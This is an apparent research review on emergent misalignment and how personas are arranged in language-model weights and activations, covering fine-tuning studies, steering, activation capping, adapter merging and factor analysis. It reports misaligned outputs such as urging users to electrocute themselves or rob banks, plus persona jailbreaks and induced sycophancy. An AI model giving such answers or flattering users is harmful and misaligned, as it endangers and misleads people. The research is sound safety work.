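The experiments so far changed traits that researchers had chosen, but training can also change traits that nobody chose. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model's answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for eradicating humanity.

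Training a model to write bad code also changed much of its character, including its attitude to humanity. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that traits are separate parts, because the training would then have left that attitude unchanged.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

How often the model misbehaves depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about its author as well as from the code itself. But the educational version did not have the same benefit in a Qwen model with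 14 billion weights, where Nadaf found misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

The effect isn't specific to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) also produced it by training models on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When they asked a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that the model already has some representation of a misaligned character, which training only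 needs to strengthen.

Also in 2025, Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller experiments, using harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, note that it appeared even in models with under a billion weights and with rank-1 adapters, so a small component can still have broad effects.

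One explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument from later work that the solution "be generally misaligned" is more stable and gives a lower training error than "be misaligned on this subject only". On this view, training produces the broad solution unless something in the data or method prevents it. The question is still open, because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

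### Whether one direction carries the change

Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for emergent misalignment in the activations of fine-tuned models. They computed a direction from a model's misaligned and aligned answers, much as one computes a persona vector. Models trained on different subjects gave very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and a direction from one model could also suppress misalignment in others. If that held generally, misalignment would itself be something like a separate part, though a far larger one than anyone meant to train.

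Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the similarity to particular attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another. They trained three adapters for a small Qwen model on the three kinds of advice and ranked 368 heads by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three adapters. The researchers then replaced the output of each adapter's top five heads with the original model's output while the model wrote its answers:

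| Adapter | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent. The test used only nine prompts, but the financial and sports results are large enough to be convincing. The medical adapter evidently also relies on other heads.

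All three training sets consist of advice, which may be why they produce such similar changes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared them with insecure code. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion weights, the average cosine between directions was 0.77 for medical and financial advice but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. The shared direction is therefore common to similar training sets, and a developer who used it to repair a model trained on a different kind of data could make that model worse.

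The spread is also uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues used the model as it was before fine-tuning to measure how close each test prompt's activations were to the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on prompts that were farther away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. When a model was simply told to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. But the correlations under the evil prompt ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models, and Olmo's was about the same as after fine-tuning. The link with distance is well supported, but this variation makes the evidence for a contrast with personas weaker.

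"Misaligned" can describe different patterns of behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 training sets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hallucination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. The researchers trained each combination of model and training set only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

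Vetter and colleagues found something similar inside the models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, many of which a person can interpret. Adding one feature for a "harmful jailbreak persona" to Gemma 3 27B made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning had reached at most 35%. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each led to a different kind of misalignment on the same prompt: megalomaniac declarations, strict views on how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. Adding random features had almost no effect. A model therefore seems to have several misaligned personas, and different training may strengthen different ones.

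### Trying to stop or remove it

Nadaf tested whether a developer could block the spread. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the same answers through a Qwen model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activations gave a few directions for recklessness. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the recklessness directions to the model without fine-tuning made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

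With the directions removed, the model also stopped learning to give bad advice on the training subject, and its score for doing so fell from 0.90 to 0. The broad trait therefore does not look like a separate part. The two measures overlap, since both depend on the same judge's alignment scores, but the experiment gives no sign that the narrow lesson can survive without the broad one.

Removal after training was harder still. Removing the directions from a finished model's activations eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit it out of the weights failed. Further training is more effective. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) give a reason for caution about such quick repairs. Realignment also seemed almost immediate there at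 first, but its apparent speed depended on minor properties of the training data. After the researchers evened these out, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned.

### Predicting how far a trait spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that links what a model learns on its training subject to what it does on others. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families, including Falcon Mamba, which isn't a transformer. For an unsafe persona, they trained the models on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, and also tested them on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. For a sycophantic persona, they trained the models to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine, and also tested them on finance, security and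 sport. A judge recorded how often each model's answers showed the persona.

Across many training settings, the rates on two subjects followed

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the share of answers that show the persona on the training subject, and p_other is the share on another subject. The probit function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1, 98% into about 2 and 16% into −1. This stretches the ends of the scale, where a few percentage points are hard to gain. The constant α sets the other subject's rate when the training subject's rate is 50%. The slope β sets how much the other subject's rate changes when the training subject's rate changes.

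For an example, take training on medical advice and testing on DIY. Mukherjee and colleagues measured a slope of 0.63 when they trained only a model's first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only its last three. Suppose that α is −0.8 in both cases, an invented value. If 98% of medical answers are unsafe, the first slope gives −0.8 + 0.63 × 2 = 0.46, which is the position of 68%. The same calculation gives the other entries:

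| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe DIY answers, slope 0.63 | Unsafe DIY answers, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 12% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 98% | 68% | 48% |

A lower slope reduces the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. Below 50%, a lower slope predicts slightly more spread, unless α also changes.

When Mukherjee and colleagues trained all the layers, the five models fell on roughly the same line for each pair of subjects. The line for medicine and DIY explained 97% of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both personas. The slope also differed for some models. From sports to medicine, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The lines are useful for rough forecasts, but they don't replace testing a new model.

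The usual ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope. In the larger Qwen model, the slopes for different adapter ranks were within 0.13 of the slope for full fine-tuning. Changing the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, also moved the slope by at most 0.13. These settings can reduce the spread, but mainly because the model also learns less of the intended behaviour. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks. The two results are compatible because rank can change how far a model moves along the line without changing its slope.

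For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. When runs that had learned the behaviour equally well were compared, training the last layers lowered the rate of unsafe answers on other subjects by a median of 2 percentage points across all 1,450 comparisons. The median reduction was 28 points in the 376 comparisons where at least half the answers on the training subject were unsafe, as expected from the example. Models fine-tuned on a reading test showed the same pattern, so the effect may have more to do with how late layers learn than with character.

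Sycophancy spread whichever layers the researchers trained, so a developer can't confine it to one setting by training only the late layers. Its rate on other subjects was about equal to its rate on the training subject. A model that learned to flatter users about law, for example, flattered them about as often when the subject was sport. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The training data may also contribute, because every example shows the model agreeing with whatever the user believes, which it can do on any subject.

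These experiments test whether one trait stays on one subject, but not whether other traits change with it, which a test of selectivity would also need to check. The judge also counted careless advice as unsafe. It classed 25.4% of the medical and DIY answers as unsafe, while Betley and colleagues' stricter test classed only 4.3% of the same answers as misaligned. The relation between the two subjects held under both tests, but most of what spread was bad advice rather than open malice.

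### What a merge keeps

A developer may merge an adapter that has a harmful trait nobody intended or noticed. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied this with adapters trained on bad medical and risky financial advice, for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. They merged the medical adapter with either the financial one or a harmless one. The table shows how much broad misalignment survived. With a misaligned partner, 100% means the weighted average of the two parents' rates. With a harmless partner, it means the medical adapter's own rate:

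| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Two misaligned adapters kept 83% to 96% at every mixture tested. The shared direction suggests why. Write the medical adapter as s + m and the financial one as s + f, where s is the change they have in common. An equal merge gives

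½(s + m) + ½(s + f) = s + ½m + ½f

so the common part stays at full strength. With a harmless adapter h, the merge gives ½s + ½m + ½h. Half of the common part remains in the weights, but almost none of the misalignment remains in the answers. The dose curve must therefore be steep, at least for these adapters, and one bad parent doesn't always spoil a merge.

The narrow harm faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. With 40% of the harmless adapter, the Qwen medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad behaviour on medical questions. If it had originally given misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones, the merged model would give them to 3% and 22%. A developer who asked only general questions might approve a model that still gives dangerous medical advice fairly often. Across four adapters and seven mixtures, the narrow harm survived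 significantly better in 22 of 28 cases and significantly worse in none.

The risk is greatest for intermediate mixtures. At an equal mixture, the narrow harm had mostly gone as well. Zhou and Rodolà also scaled the harmless adapter to match the size of the harmful one, which developers don't normally do. Without that scaling, one strongly aligned adapter removed both kinds of harm when it made up only 10% of the mixture, while a mathematics adapter left the same gap between the two as before.

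How much misalignment survives also depends on the merging rule. With 10% of a harmless adapter, plain addition and DARE kept about 85% of the Qwen model's broad misalignment, while TIES kept 48%. TIES also removed more of the narrow behaviour, although it is designed to protect what each parent has learned. This is useful when the learned behaviour is harmful, but a developer merging wanted traits would lose them in the same way.

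Zhou and Rodolà think the narrow behaviour is stored more redundantly. When they kept only a random subset of an adapter's entries, without merging it with anything, the narrow behaviour again survived better. With 60% of the entries left, it kept about 30% of its strength in Qwen and 20% in Llama, while broad misalignment never exceeded about 10%. Alternatively, a medical question may need a weaker push because it resembles the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues' result on distance fits this explanation, but the merging experiments can't show which of the two is right.

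A merged model may also keep some of the trait even if it scores low on tests for it. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which repaired models passed standard tests but became misaligned again in particular contexts. Zhou and Rodolà used only standard questions, with eight in each set, so their results don't show whether a diluted trait can return.

### What only joint training produces

The reverse problem is getting a merged model to show a wanted behaviour that none of its parents has. Zhou and Rodolà studied this with activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model read another model's activations and answer questions about them. One parent had learned to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about the instructions another model had received. A third oracle had trained on both tasks together. The test, which none of the oracles had trained for, was to find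 a secret word that another model had learned to conceal.

The jointly trained oracle found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, regardless of the merging rule or coefficients. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification skill, so merging preserved a trained skill and failed mainly on the untrained one.

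Most of the joint oracle's weight change lay outside the parents' span, so no weighted merge of the parents could fully reproduce it. The best combination reproduced only 37% of the change, measured by squared size, in a Qwen model and 30% in a Gemma model. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added the missing part to the best combination, accuracy rose steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. When they applied the missing part alone, the model found no words. Because the missing part worked only together with the rest, a developer could not have stored it as a separate skill and added it to other merges.

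A character could depend on joint training in the same way. Suppose one adapter learns honesty from blunt answers and another learns kindness from comforting ones. Learning to tell someone an unwelcome truth tactfully may require examples that call for both at once. The merged model would be somewhat honest and somewhat kind but might never be tactful. This is an analogy, since finding secret words is a skill and nobody has run the experiment on character traits.

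Nadaf's closest equivalent, on emergent misalignment, gave mixed results. With the same total amount of data, one adapter trained on four kinds of harmful data raised the probability of misaligned answers more than a merge of four separately trained adapters did. But it raised the probability of aligned answers by even more, so its preference for misaligned answers was weaker than the merge's. When a judge scored written answers, training on four subjects did not reliably produce more misalignment than training on one. The oracle result shows that a merge can miss what joint training produces, but it does not show how often this happens with character.

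### Habits without stated values

If narrow training can change a model's values for the worse, training on ordinary habits might also give it new values. In *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters*, Tekparmak trained adapters for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on first-person descriptions of devout life. Each training set had only about 90 entries on matters such as diet, dress, prayer times and money. The entries stated no values and never named the religion. Six sets each covered one tradition, a seventh combined them, an eighth described secular habits and a ninth had shuffled entries. Tekparmak trained three adapters on each set, for a total of 27.

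The adapters changed the persona much more clearly than the values. In six of seven cases, the model stopped describing itself as an AI and answered open questions about its worldview as a particular human believer, although no prompt mentioned religion. On a test of everyday moral judgement, the adapters for Jewish and Muslim habits raised the score by 0.050 and 0.042. Tekparmak reports that these gains, based on three runs each, are not robust. They are also relative to the original model, not the secular control, so some of the gain could come from training on any first-person account of daily life.

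The change of persona is less surprising than it sounds, because first-person entries about meals and clothes already imply a human speaker. The model still had to infer what kind of person would have all these habits, and it then answered as that person on subjects the data had not covered. We can't tell from a score for everyday moral judgement whether it would also choose as that person when two values conflict.

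## Measurements of how traits are laid out in weights and activations

Much of the evidence so far suggests that training and steering bring out characters a model could already produce. If so, those characters may be arranged inside the model in a way that researchers can map. With a good map, a developer might be able to tell which traits can change separately before training an adapter.

Cosine similarity compares two directions at a time. Principal component analysis takes many directions and finds the few axes along which they vary most. Factor analysis starts from a table R of correlations between traits and looks for a few hidden variables that would account for it:

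R ≈ ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Λ shows how strongly each trait depends on each factor, Φ gives the correlations between factors, and Ψ gives the variance specific to each trait that the factors don't explain.

These methods describe how traits are arranged, but they don't show that the model uses this arrangement. For example, if every friendly character in a study also gives long answers, the main component might track length, and the friendly characters would still cluster at one end. A researcher could easily mistake that component for friendliness unless they moved the activations along it and found that the answers became longer but no friendlier.

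### Distance from the default assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. They averaged the activations over the answers that a judge accepted as in character, then looked for the main components.

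The activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, but 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation between roles. The method tends to find few components, because averaging over hundreds of answers hides anything a role does only on certain questions. In ordinary chats, the same components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects what the answers were about.

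The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The default assistant was almost at one end of this component but towards the middle of the next nine. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the first component again separated traits expected of an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) from traits that training discourages (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

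The design may have made this component more prominent, because some roles contributed two averages, one from answers in which the model fully took on the character and one from answers in which it still called itself an AI. These pairs differ mainly in how far the model has moved from its default. But the default assistant was not among the roles used to find the components, so the design did not determine its position at the end.

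The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over fully adopted roles, and steered models along it. When they told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered without steering that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and much less often when the researchers steered towards the assistant.

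Steering two base models along the axis towards the assistant also made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters the model learned in pretraining.

An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Moving away from the default makes harmful characters more likely, though the distance doesn't measure how harmful a character is.

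To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

h → h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If τ is 5 and the activations are at 3, the formula adds 2v to bring them up to 5. If they are at 7, it changes nothing. Ordinary steering instead shifts the activations by the same amount wherever they are.

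Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and τ after comparing many settings on these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts. They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, including one in which Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. None of the four ability tests covers fiction, where a user may want the model to abandon its usual manner.

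Capping can keep a whole character stable, but it doesn't isolate a trait. The axis runs from transparent, grounded and flexible to enigmatic, subversive and dramatic, so a cap restricts all of these together. A single direction may also not capture a whole persona. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) treats a persona as a set of directions. A researcher trains a classifier to detect the persona, removes the direction the classifier relies on, trains another on what remains, and repeats. If a classifier can still detect the persona after the first removal, steering or capping one direction controls only part of it.

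### Five factors from 134 adapters

The draft study *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026) maps traits in the weights instead. It extends the approach of *Persona Cartography* from ten adapters to 134, all for Qwen3.5-4B and each trained on one adjective. A hundred of the adjectives are standard markers of the Big Five, with 20 for each trait, covering both its high and low ends. The other 34 come from a wider list of personality words.

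Adapters for adjectives at the same end of a Big Five trait had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with −0.08 for opposite ends. To check whether training alone produces this pattern, the researchers trained a second set of adapters after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half of each adjective's pairs, and factor analysis found no factors in that set.

In the real set, the researchers kept five factors and compared each with the Big Five by its congruence,

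Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² Σyᵢ²)

where xᵢ is how strongly adjective i depends on the factor and yᵢ is how strongly it should depend on the Big Five trait. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and researchers usually require at least 0.85 for a fair one:

| Factor found | Closest Big Five trait | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.41 |
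| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 |
| Imagination | Intellect (openness) | 0.68 |

None of the five factors is a fair match by that standard. The model separates being fearful and withdrawn from being excitable, whereas the Big Five separates anxiety from introversion. The partial match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because psychologists derived the Big Five largely from how people use such adjectives, and the model learned the same words from human text. The number of factors is partly a choice, since a standard test suggested nine under one assumption and five under a stricter one.

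The draft also shows that two adapters can be related even when the cosine between them is near zero. The researchers retrained 40 of the adapters on the same data from a different random starting point. Each new adapter had a cosine of only about 0.02 with its original, but was still closer to it than to any of the other 133 adapters. The pattern of cosines among the new adapters was also almost identical to the pattern among the originals.

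LoRA adapters trained from different starting points can be nearly orthogonal and still carry the same trait, because an adapter's matrix A starts at random. A rank-64 adapter therefore responds to about 64 random directions out of 2,560, and two random sets of this size overlap by only 64/2,560 = 0.025. This problem doesn't affect the cosines that Sun and colleagues found among their personality vectors, because full fine-tuning has no such random matrix.

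The same factors appeared when the researchers prompted the model to show the traits instead of training it to. They gave the unmodified model each adjective's description as a system prompt and averaged the activations over its answers to 64 questions. After they rotated and scaled one set of five-factor positions to fit the other, the two sets shared 74% of their variation, compared with 4% when the traits were shuffled. Traits' positions on the warmth factor in the weights correlated at 0.92 with their positions in the activations. Some of the agreement probably comes from using the same written descriptions for training and prompting. Even so, the result suggests that the adapters draw on an arrangement of traits that the model already has.

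One practical use of the map, scoring training examples, doesn't depend on the names of the factors. An example's score is how much a small step along an adapter's direction would raise the probability of the example's answer. By this measure, each trait's training data matched its own adapter best in all 134 cases. A developer might use these scores to find data that would push a model towards an unwanted trait, although the researchers had run only a small test of selecting data this way.

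The map was much less useful for predicting behaviour. Adding or subtracting a factor usually moved the matching trait, but every subtraction also lowered both conscientiousness and intellect. The study's median error in predicting mixtures was 53%, measured on ten combinations of the five Big Five directions. When a mixture was predicted to move the judge's scores by 2 points, the prediction was typically off by about 1 point, which was 2.5 times the error expected from noise in those scores.

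Some of the error may come from the seven-point scale, since the unmodified model already scored 5.7 for conscientiousness, which left little room for an increase. The answers were also hard to judge because about 59% of them stopped mid-sentence at the length limit, according to *Behaviour*, a page from the Personality in weight space project. The researchers conclude that "the geometry replicates and the behaviour does not add up". Weight changes always add exactly as numbers, so measuring the weights alone could not have revealed this failure.

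In the same project, a large gap in the map of adapters turned out not to correspond to a trait. The researchers at first took it for a disposition that English has no word for. They trained adapters for three candidate adjectives (cavalier, blasé and insouciant), but all three landed farther from the gap than existing adapters did. The gap was also no larger than a shuffled control when they transferred it to activations, and the effects of steering towards it were no more predictable than those of steering in a random direction.

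### What self-description adds

As in *Open Character Training*, the adapters had a second stage of training on transcripts that the model wrote in character. This stage added the same direction to all 134 adapters. The direction made up 15% of each second-stage adapter's squared size. With only this direction added to the original model, "Here are a few options for the message" became "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now", and the share of answers spoken in the first person as a character rose from zero to 46%.

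An adapter for any trait, or for none, may therefore teach the model to speak as somebody with feelings, which could explain some of the control adapter's effects in *Persona Cartography*. The direction would also resemble the part that Sun and colleagues' personality vectors seem to share. The researchers were still testing trait-free transcripts when they wrote the draft, so the direction may come from training on any text the model wrote itself.

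The second stage's adapters for opposite traits were also more alike than the first stage's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 compared with −0.08. Adding the second stage still strengthened the intended trait in eight of ten tests. It therefore seems to make a character stronger but its parts harder to isolate.

### When an adapter works like a steering vector

An adapter's effect on the activations can differ for every prompt, because it multiplies whatever input it receives. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how much of its effect depends on those differences. If z is the input to a matrix and μ is the average input, the adapter's contribution splits into two parts:

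ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

An adapter's changes to a model's activations can be split into a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies. Researchers trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models and then ran each adapter with only one of the parts. On four targets they call traits, the constant part alone kept 88% of the effect on average, and the varying part alone kept 33%. The two figures don't have to add up to 100% because later layers process the changes nonlinearly.

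An adapter reduced to its constant part adds a fixed vector to the output of each matrix, whatever the prompt. This is activation steering with many vectors, all learned in training. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) likewise write of emergent misalignment that if fine-tuning adds a constant vector along a persona vector, it does exactly what steering does.

Gröger and colleagues also trained the constant vectors directly, one per layer. On 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning, models with these vectors averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for models with the adapters and 62.0% for the original models. A constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt, such as repeating the prompt's last word, because the original model can already follow that rule. By the same reasoning, a constant vector might make a model refuse only harmful requests, but these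 experiments didn't test that.

The traits were stylistic, such as answering in French or in bullet points, so the 88% figure is weak evidence about values. The figure also depends partly on the low-rank restriction. When training could change every entry of the matrices, the constant part kept only 69% of the effect on traits.

Trained vectors also differ from ordinary persona vectors. On the same four traits, trained vectors produced the target behaviour 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the best of three methods that extract a vector from activations. Heyman and Vandeputte had also found that training the direction made steering much stronger. An adapter may therefore resemble a good steering vector, but not the one a researcher would get by averaging activations.

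Gröger and colleagues rotated the vector for one trait towards the vector for another while keeping its length fixed. It kept 90% of its original effect at 13° but only half at 26°. At 26°, 90% of the vector's length still lies along the original direction (cos 26° ≈ 0.90). Across all nine behaviours they studied, shrinking a vector to 80% of its length typically reduced its effect by only about a tenth. Most of the loss from rotation therefore seems to come from interference by the second trait, which appears even between simple styles.

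If adapters work much like steering vectors, they should have little advantage once both receive the same training. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research question behind *Persona Cartography* before that paper was public, and six days to write its own paper. The agent made weight directions for formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical styles. It then gave a rival steering method, activation directions, the same training budget. At matched capacity, the weight directions were no better than the activation directions, which overturned the agent's main claim.

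David Africa, who worked on *Persona Cartography*, reviewed the agent's paper and rejected it. The agent had picked the five traits by hand and scored them mainly by counting words typical of each trait, which training on text typical of that trait would raise anyway. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the much larger study by Gröger and colleagues. It also gives a reason to doubt earlier comparisons, such as the one by Maiya and colleagues, in which the adapters had extensive training and the steering vectors had none. Such tests may show the benefit of training rather than of changing weights.

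### Subnetworks already in the model

In the ICLR paper *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about weights. They argue that a model already contains a separate subnetwork for each persona, which a developer can expose by switching off other connections. Lambert points out that a persona vector is added to the activations, while this method multiplies some of the weights by zero.

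The researchers run a few hundred or a few thousand examples of a persona through the model and score each weight by

Sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| × Aⱼ

where Aⱼ is the average size of input j on those examples. For each output, they keep the weights with the highest scores. Take an output with three weights, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.5. If the average inputs for an introverted persona are 0.1, 2 and 1, the scores are 0.09, 0.4 and 0.5, so a developer who keeps two weights drops the first. If the inputs for an extraverted persona are 1, 0.3 and 1, the scores are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.5, and the second weight goes instead. For opposed personas, a variant scores weights by how differently the two personas use them.

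This needs no training, and it beat prompting on a test of whether Llama 2 13B gave the answers expected of three kinds of persona. The table shows accuracy:

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 41.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
| Subnetworks, contrastive variant | 56.5% | 64.5% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 97.5% |

The results show that removing weights can bring out a persona, but the subnetworks for different personas overlap heavily. For opposite ends of the four Myers-Briggs dimensions, the selected weights differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average, with the largest difference between introversion and extraversion. Some types failed to separate at all. For example, the activations for INFJ and INFP had a cosine similarity of 0.99 near the end of the network. The contrastive variant assigns disputed weights to one persona or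 the other, so the method itself creates some of the separation.

Two networks that share about 99% of their selections are better described as one network with small adjustments, though the 1% difference could still matter, since small changes elsewhere have had large effects. The method also removes up to 60% of the connections in each layer, whereas a constant shift keeps them all. Lambert warns that removing them could harm fluency, recall or reasoning in ways that coarse tests miss. Both methods support the idea that a model already has the capacity for many characters, and neither requires each character to have its own part.

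### Which thing has the character

If a language model has something like beliefs and desires, these measurements also bear on the philosophical question of what has them. It could be the whole model, the hardware that runs it, or the model as it takes part in one conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the virtual instance is the best of these older answers. Within a conversation, attention carries information, including plans, from earlier tokens to later ones. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, for example, it can represent the final word before it starts the second line.

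Personas complicate this answer because one conversation can contain several. Beckmann and Butlin start from three hypotheses. The first is that a persona vector controls behaviour across most subjects, which they consider well supported. The second, which they consider promising, is that a few such vectors form a space of characters. The third is that this space contains distinct regions in which a model tends to settle. This last hypothesis matters most for their argument but has the least evidence.

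In a small experiment of their own, they took a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to speak as a conscious being and altered the stored activations for the model's earlier words along the Assistant Axis, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. The character therefore persisted partly through the stored activations.

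Beckmann and Butlin develop two further answers from this. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. If a different persona replaces the assistant, the conversation has contained two minds. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that produces a given persona, so the same mind is present in every conversation where that persona appears.

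The main objection to the instance-persona view is that the new persona has access to everything the old one stored, much as a person whose character changes after a brain injury still remembers life before it. We usually say that such a person has changed, not that somebody else has taken over. The model-persona view has the reverse problem, because two conversations with the same persona share no memories, and the persona may believe something in one that it denies in the other.

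The model-persona view also depends on personas having real boundaries, and the evidence for these is mixed. Ordinary questions can bring a model back to the assistant persona, which suggests that the assistant is a stable region. But Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, so other characters may be less stable. A single "evil" region is also doubtful, because Vetter and colleagues found several misaligned personas, and insecure code and bad medical advice moved one model in unrelated directions.

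The most relevant evidence on values comes from work, cited by Beckmann and Butlin, on a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant, the value along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model has an evil persona, the value is high for phishing. The model seems to use the same mechanism to represent preferences in both cases, while the persona determines what it prefers. If so, a developer could not remove the mechanism for bad preferences without also removing the mechanism for good ones.

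Personas may also differ in depth. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that an assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model more deeply induced into the role does not. They treat the first as a role the assistant plays and the second as a change of persona. On their model-persona view, a model would have only one mind if training left the assistant as its only available persona. Emergent misalignment shows that current training leaves other personas available.
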